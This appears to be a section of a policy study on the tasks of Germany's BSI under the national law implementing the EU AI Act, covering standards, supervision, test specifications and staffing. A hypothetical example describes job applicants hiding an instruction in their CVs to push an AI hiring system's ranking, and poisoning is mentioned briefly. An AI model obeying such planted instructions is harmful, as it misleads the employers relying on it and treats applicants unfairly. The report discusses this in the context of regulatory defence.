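BSI has described its work on standards in general terms. In *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung* (2024), its president, Claudia Plattner, presented test criteria, methods and tools for AI as a step towards norms and standards. She also offered to coordinate the German states' contributions to future AI standards, though she noted on the same slide that there was no legal framework for such cooperation. These statements show that BSI wants to influence standards, but they do not mention a post in JTC 21 or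 a contribution to prEN 18282.

The European documents do not show what influence BSI had on the draft either. The German roadmap listed its authors by name, whereas prEN 18282 identifies only the committee, the working group and the Danish secretariat. JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so someone from BSI would appear as an expert from DIN or DKE, as would someone from Siemens. The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another, but it does not prevent BSI from reporting what its own staff have done, which BSI has not yet done in detail.

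Clauses 7 to 11 of prEN 18282 are similar to AIC4's security criteria, but the overlap does not prove that AIC4 influenced the standard. Most security standards take a similar approach, and the five attacks come from the AI Act.

ETSI, the third European standards body, has published its own standard on AI security, EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes it as a set of baseline requirements from a system's design to the end of its life. A provider can already use it to find weaknesses. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, so ETSI's standard does not replace prEN 18282.

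In 2025, while the standard was still in development, BSI published QUAIDAL, a catalogue of quality criteria for training data. It helps a provider assess whether its data are good enough for the intended use. For example, if a medical data set contains few older patients or many missing values, the provider can find the problem before training a model. QUAIDAL mainly concerns Article 10 of the AI Act, on data and data governance, which prEN 18282 leaves to other standards.

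Good data management also makes poisoning harder. But quality criteria measure the data, not how a finished model behaves under attack, and a careful attacker will try to make poisoned data look normal. QUAIDAL is guidance from a national authority, not a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity, though a provider can use its results as evidence.

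## Germany's implementing law and BSI's tasks under it, 2025 to 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities for the AI Act. Germany missed that date by almost a year. The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation had a draft law in September 2025, and in February 2026 the government sent a bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's 16 states, as particularly urgent. The Bundestag received it on 9 March as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), with detailed explanatory notes. Its digital committee held a hearing on 23 March. The final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day.

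The main part of this law is KI-MIG, which assigns tasks to German authorities and sets out how they work together. It creates no new obligations for companies that build or use AI, because those come directly from the AI Act.

BSI's main tasks are in §§ 3 and 10, and the Bundestag kept the government's proposed wording on BSI in both. Under § 3, BSI authorises the assessors of biometric AI. In its notes on § 3, the government still writes that the Bundesnetzagentur would do this at first, but that sentence is probably left over from an earlier version.

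### Who supervises what

The Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority unless KI-MIG names another one. There are quite a few exceptions:

| AI systems | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, including biometrics in these areas | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
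| Systems directly connected with regulated financial business, such as credit scoring by a bank | BaFin, the financial supervisor |
| Systems in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | The existing authority for the product |
| Systems that public bodies of the Länder, including municipalities, sell or use | An authority under Land law |
| Systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority under Land law |

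BSI does not appear in this list, but it has one area of its own, the authorisation of notified bodies for biometrics.

### Authorising the assessors of biometric AI

Under § 3(2), BSI is the notifying authority for the biometric systems in Annex III. Under § 3(4), the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS), Germany's national accreditation body, evaluates a testing company that wants to assess face recognition software and monitors it afterwards. The company must satisfy DAkkS before BSI decides whether to authorise it.

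BSI can put a time limit on the authorisation, attach conditions or reserve the right to withdraw it. The authorisation takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects.

In its statement for the hearing, *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), BSI welcomed this task and pointed to its existing expertise in biometrics. The task is fairly narrow, since DAkkS does most of the examining. BSI has no say when the Bundesnetzagentur itself acts as the notified body, for example for a face recognition system that the federal police want to use. According to the Bundesregierung, the Bundesnetzagentur needs no authorisation for that role.

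It is not entirely clear whether BSI can fine a notified body. A notified body that withholds required information from its notifying authority risks a fine of up to €50,000. § 17 gives the power to impose such fines to the notifying authority named in the first sentence of § 3(2), but BSI is named only in the second sentence, as a temporary substitute. BSI could argue that it takes over the whole task, including fines, but a notified body could contest a fine on the ground that § 17 refers only to the authority in the first sentence.

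### What happens when BSI suspects a security failure

If BSI suspects that a high-risk system fails the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, § 10(2) requires it to tell the responsible market surveillance authority.

In spring 2028, BSI staff look at a hiring system that many German companies use. They find that applicants can reach the top of the ranking by hiding an instruction in their CV. The provider built the system on another company's language model, so the case does not fall to the AI Office in Brussels. BSI informs the Bundesnetzagentur and sends a reasoned assessment, which the Bundesregierung expects it to do in most cases. The assessment contains the manipulated CVs and the rankings they produced.

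The Bundesnetzagentur now has to consider whether to act. It can demand the technical documentation, inspect the provider's offices without warning during business hours or test the system remotely. It might conclude that the provider's defences are appropriate and close the case. If it finds a breach, it can order the provider to correct the system, and restrict or ban its sale if the provider does not. A challenge by the provider normally suspends the order, unless the Bundesnetzagentur has ordered immediate enforcement. When its examination ends, the Bundesnetzagentur tells BSI the result.

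BSI cannot order the correction itself, because § 11 gives the powers of investigation and enforcement only to the market surveillance authorities. KI-MIG also sets no deadline for the Bundesnetzagentur's examination and provides no procedure for BSI if it thinks the result is wrong. BSI can send more evidence, but the Bundesnetzagentur decides. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the provider deals with one authority, which can weigh security together with accuracy, data quality and the other requirements. The drawback is that the office with the most security expertise depends on another authority to act on its findings.

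If a city's personnel department used the same software, an authority of the Land would be responsible for that use. BSI would then have to report to that authority as well.

The duty to report has applied since July 2026, but it will have little practical effect before December 2027, because no system can breach the security requirements until they apply.

According to the German government's notes, § 10 also does not apply to medical devices, because they fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The text of § 10 contains no such exception and refers to high-risk systems in general. On the government's reading, BSI would have no duty under § 10 to report a diagnostic system that leaks patient data, although KI-MIG does not forbid it from doing so.

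### Are the joint test specifications binding?

The Bundesnetzagentur needs criteria for deciding whether the hiring system is secure enough, so § 10(2) requires the agency and BSI to write joint specifications for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. These cover the duty in Article 15 and the security information that providers must include in the instructions for use. They could be BSI's most important contribution to enforcement, because they would give German authorities a shared idea of what "appropriate" security means even if the European standard is late or vague.

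BSI described them at the hearing as "verbindliche Vorgaben" (binding specifications). The word "binding" does not appear in § 10, so this is an interpretation.

The wording gives it some support. A "Vorgabe" is normally something to be followed, and in § 5 the legislature used a weaker word, "Prüfempfehlungen" (test recommendations), for material that the Bundesnetzagentur may offer other authorities. The Bundesregierung also writes in its notes that the authorities base their examination on these criteria, without presenting them as optional. An authority that ignored the criteria would at least have to explain why.

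According to the same notes, however, the AI Act alone determines which requirements companies must meet and what they must prove, and it does so uniformly across Europe. If the specifications called for a test with a hundred manipulated CVs and the hiring system failed it, the Bundesnetzagentur would have strong evidence, but it would still have to show a breach of Article 15, and a court could find the test too strict. A provider that followed a harmonised standard would also have the presumption of conformity, whatever the German specifications required.

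The specifications can therefore fairly be called "binding" on how the authorities work, but they do not impose obligations on companies. There is some doubt whether they bind the Länder authorities, because KI-MIG does not expressly oblige the Länder to apply a document written by two federal agencies and provides no means of enforcing this. Nor does § 10 require the two agencies to publish the specifications, though providers would like to know how an authority will test their product.

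The joint specifications do not apply to the supervision of financial companies, which already have their own EU security law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). BaFin writes separate specifications for them, in agreement with the Bundesnetzagentur and BSI. In its notes, the Bundesregierung instead describes the Bundesnetzagentur and the security authority as writing the specifications, with BaFin's agreement required, but the text of the law takes precedence.

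### Why the law mostly avoids BSI's name

The tasks in § 10 belong to "the market surveillance authority to be designated under Article 52(2)" of the CRA, and only the last paragraph names BSI. Each member state has to designate such an authority. The Bundesregierung expected KI-MIG to take effect before Germany had done so, and it did not want to pre-empt that decision in a law about AI. BSI, as the central federal body for information security, therefore carries out the tasks until Germany designates the authority.

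BSI will keep the reports, the joint specifications, the standards work and the authorisation of biometric assessors if Germany designates it, but these tasks will move to another authority if Germany chooses one, without any change to KI-MIG. BSI's role under the AI Act is therefore less secure than it suggested in its statement to the Bundestag, where it described these tasks as its own.

The link to the CRA also has a practical reason, which is that many high-risk AI systems are products with digital elements and fall under both laws. Two articles of the CRA, as the Bundesregierung explains them, deal with the overlap:

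- Article 12(1) lets a high-risk AI system satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act on cybersecurity by meeting the requirements in Annex I of the CRA.
- Under Article 52(14), the authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems under the AI Act also supervise them under the CRA. They must cooperate with the CRA authority and pass on findings that matter for its work.

Under the second rule, the Bundesnetzagentur would enforce both laws for the hiring system. Even if BSI became Germany's CRA authority, with powers over routers and smart door locks, it would not gain the power to order a correction to that system.

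Article 12 also explains why the government's notes on the joint specifications refer to the CRA's Annex I, although § 10(2) mentions only requirements of the AI Act. The government says the specifications should ensure that authorities across Germany apply the annex in the same way. If compliance with one set of requirements counts as compliance with the other, the specifications will have to deal with both. BSI may have had this in mind when it told the Bundestag that market surveillance under the two laws needed to work together smoothly, which was the only open task it named.

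### Coordination and work on standards

KI-MIG sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre helps other authorities with difficult decisions and tries to ensure that they answer general legal questions consistently, but it cannot instruct them. Under § 5, it can call in other federal agencies in individual cases, and BSI expects to advise on complex technical questions in such cases.

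The Bundestag amended § 5 to let the centre create a joint AI committee of the federal government and the Länder. The version in the Bundesgesetzblatt expressly includes the CRA authority alongside the market surveillance authorities. This could give security a regular place in the discussions, but the centre does not have to create the committee. § 5 also lacks the rule that lets BSI stand in until the CRA authority is designated, so BSI would have to rely on an invitation until then.

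§ 9 imposes a firmer duty on market surveillance authorities to involve other authorities whose responsibilities are affected, including the data protection authorities, the competition authority and the CRA authority. The list is not exhaustive, and the Bundesregierung names BSI in its notes. The authorities may exchange trade secrets and personal data where strictly necessary, so the Bundesnetzagentur could show BSI a provider's confidential test results.

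Under its European mandate in § 10(3), BSI takes part in preparing the Commission's guidelines on Article 15(5), the harmonised standards on the same paragraph, and any common specifications the Commission decides to write. BSI had already worked on AI standards for years, but it now has a legal duty to do so.

The mandate gives BSI no seat or vote. The Commission writes the guidelines and the national standards bodies vote on the standards, so BSI has to persuade others in both cases. BSI was therefore too optimistic when it told the Bundestag that it ensures national expertise flows directly into European standardisation. KI-MIG also took effect two weeks after the German enquiry on prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, had closed. BSI did not need a mandate to comment, but the new duty came too late to require it to comment on that draft.

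Two other German agencies also work on AI standards. Under § 12, the Bundesnetzagentur contributes expertise to national and international standards committees on AI. BaFin works on the cybersecurity standards wherever DORA is affected. KI-MIG does not require BSI and these two agencies to agree on a position first, so they will have to arrange that themselves if they want to present a single German position.

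### Thirteen posts

Germany's federal government estimated that BSI would need 13 additional posts, 11 of them in the higher civil service, at a total cost of about €2.5 million a year. It estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 posts for support such as personnel and IT. Whether the agencies get these posts depends on the annual budgets.

The bill also lists the working time for each task, which makes it possible to work out roughly how BSI's 13 posts divide up:

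| BSI's task | Posts (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with other authorities, including expert opinions (§ 9) | 9 |
| Suspected failures, guidelines, standards and common specifications (§ 10) | 3 |
| Authorising assessors of biometric AI (§ 3) | 1 |

The government evidently expected BSI to spend most of its time answering other authorities' questions. Three posts seem few for everything in § 10. The same people would have to look into suspicious systems in every sector, follow a European standard through its revisions and comment on the Commission's guidelines. BSI can draw on its existing AI staff, but they have their own research and testing to do.

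The government admitted that the figures were uncertain. The agencies had found it hard to estimate their workload because they had no comparable task to go by.

### The argument over divided supervision

This structure can be criticised for spreading scarce expertise in AI security over many authorities. Every Land authority that supervises lifts, toys or machines may now have to judge whether an AI system is secure, and different authorities may reach different conclusions about similar products. The Bundesregierung expected the law to cost public authorities €49 million a year, with about €33 million of that falling on the Länder and municipalities.

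The AI Act allowed Germany to have its data protection authorities supervise AI in policing, migration and justice. The government rejected this option, warning of unclear responsibilities, conflicting interpretations and several authorities competing for the same few AI specialists. All three problems can also arise between the Bundesnetzagentur, BaFin and the product authorities of the 16 Länder.

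The government defends the chosen structure by arguing that a single authority for all AI systems might have required a treaty with the Länder, which would have taken too long. It adds that the existing authorities know their products and that companies can keep the contacts they have. For public bodies of the Länder, it saw no real choice, since in its view the constitution does not allow a federal authority to supervise them. The argument about time is the weakest, because the EU deadline had passed half a year before the bill reached parliament, though a treaty would certainly have made the delay worse. The argument about product knowledge is better, because an inspector who understands lifts will see more quickly than an AI specialist what a manipulated control system could do to the passengers.

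The division among authorities probably does the least harm in security because, outside finance and medical devices, one office, BSI, reports suspected failures to all of them and helps write the criteria they use. This works only if BSI has enough staff and the Länder accept the criteria.

At the hearing, BSI called its cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur the core of the bill. It did not criticise the division of responsibilities or ask for enforcement powers of its own. This is weak evidence that the arrangement will work, because a federal agency is unlikely to criticise a government bill in public.

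The German government plans to evaluate the structure within three years, by the summer of 2029. It intends to ask the authorities whether they have enough money, equipment and staff, and how well they work with the coordination centre. By then the authorities will have about 20 months' experience with the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems, but only a year's with those for AI in regulated products.
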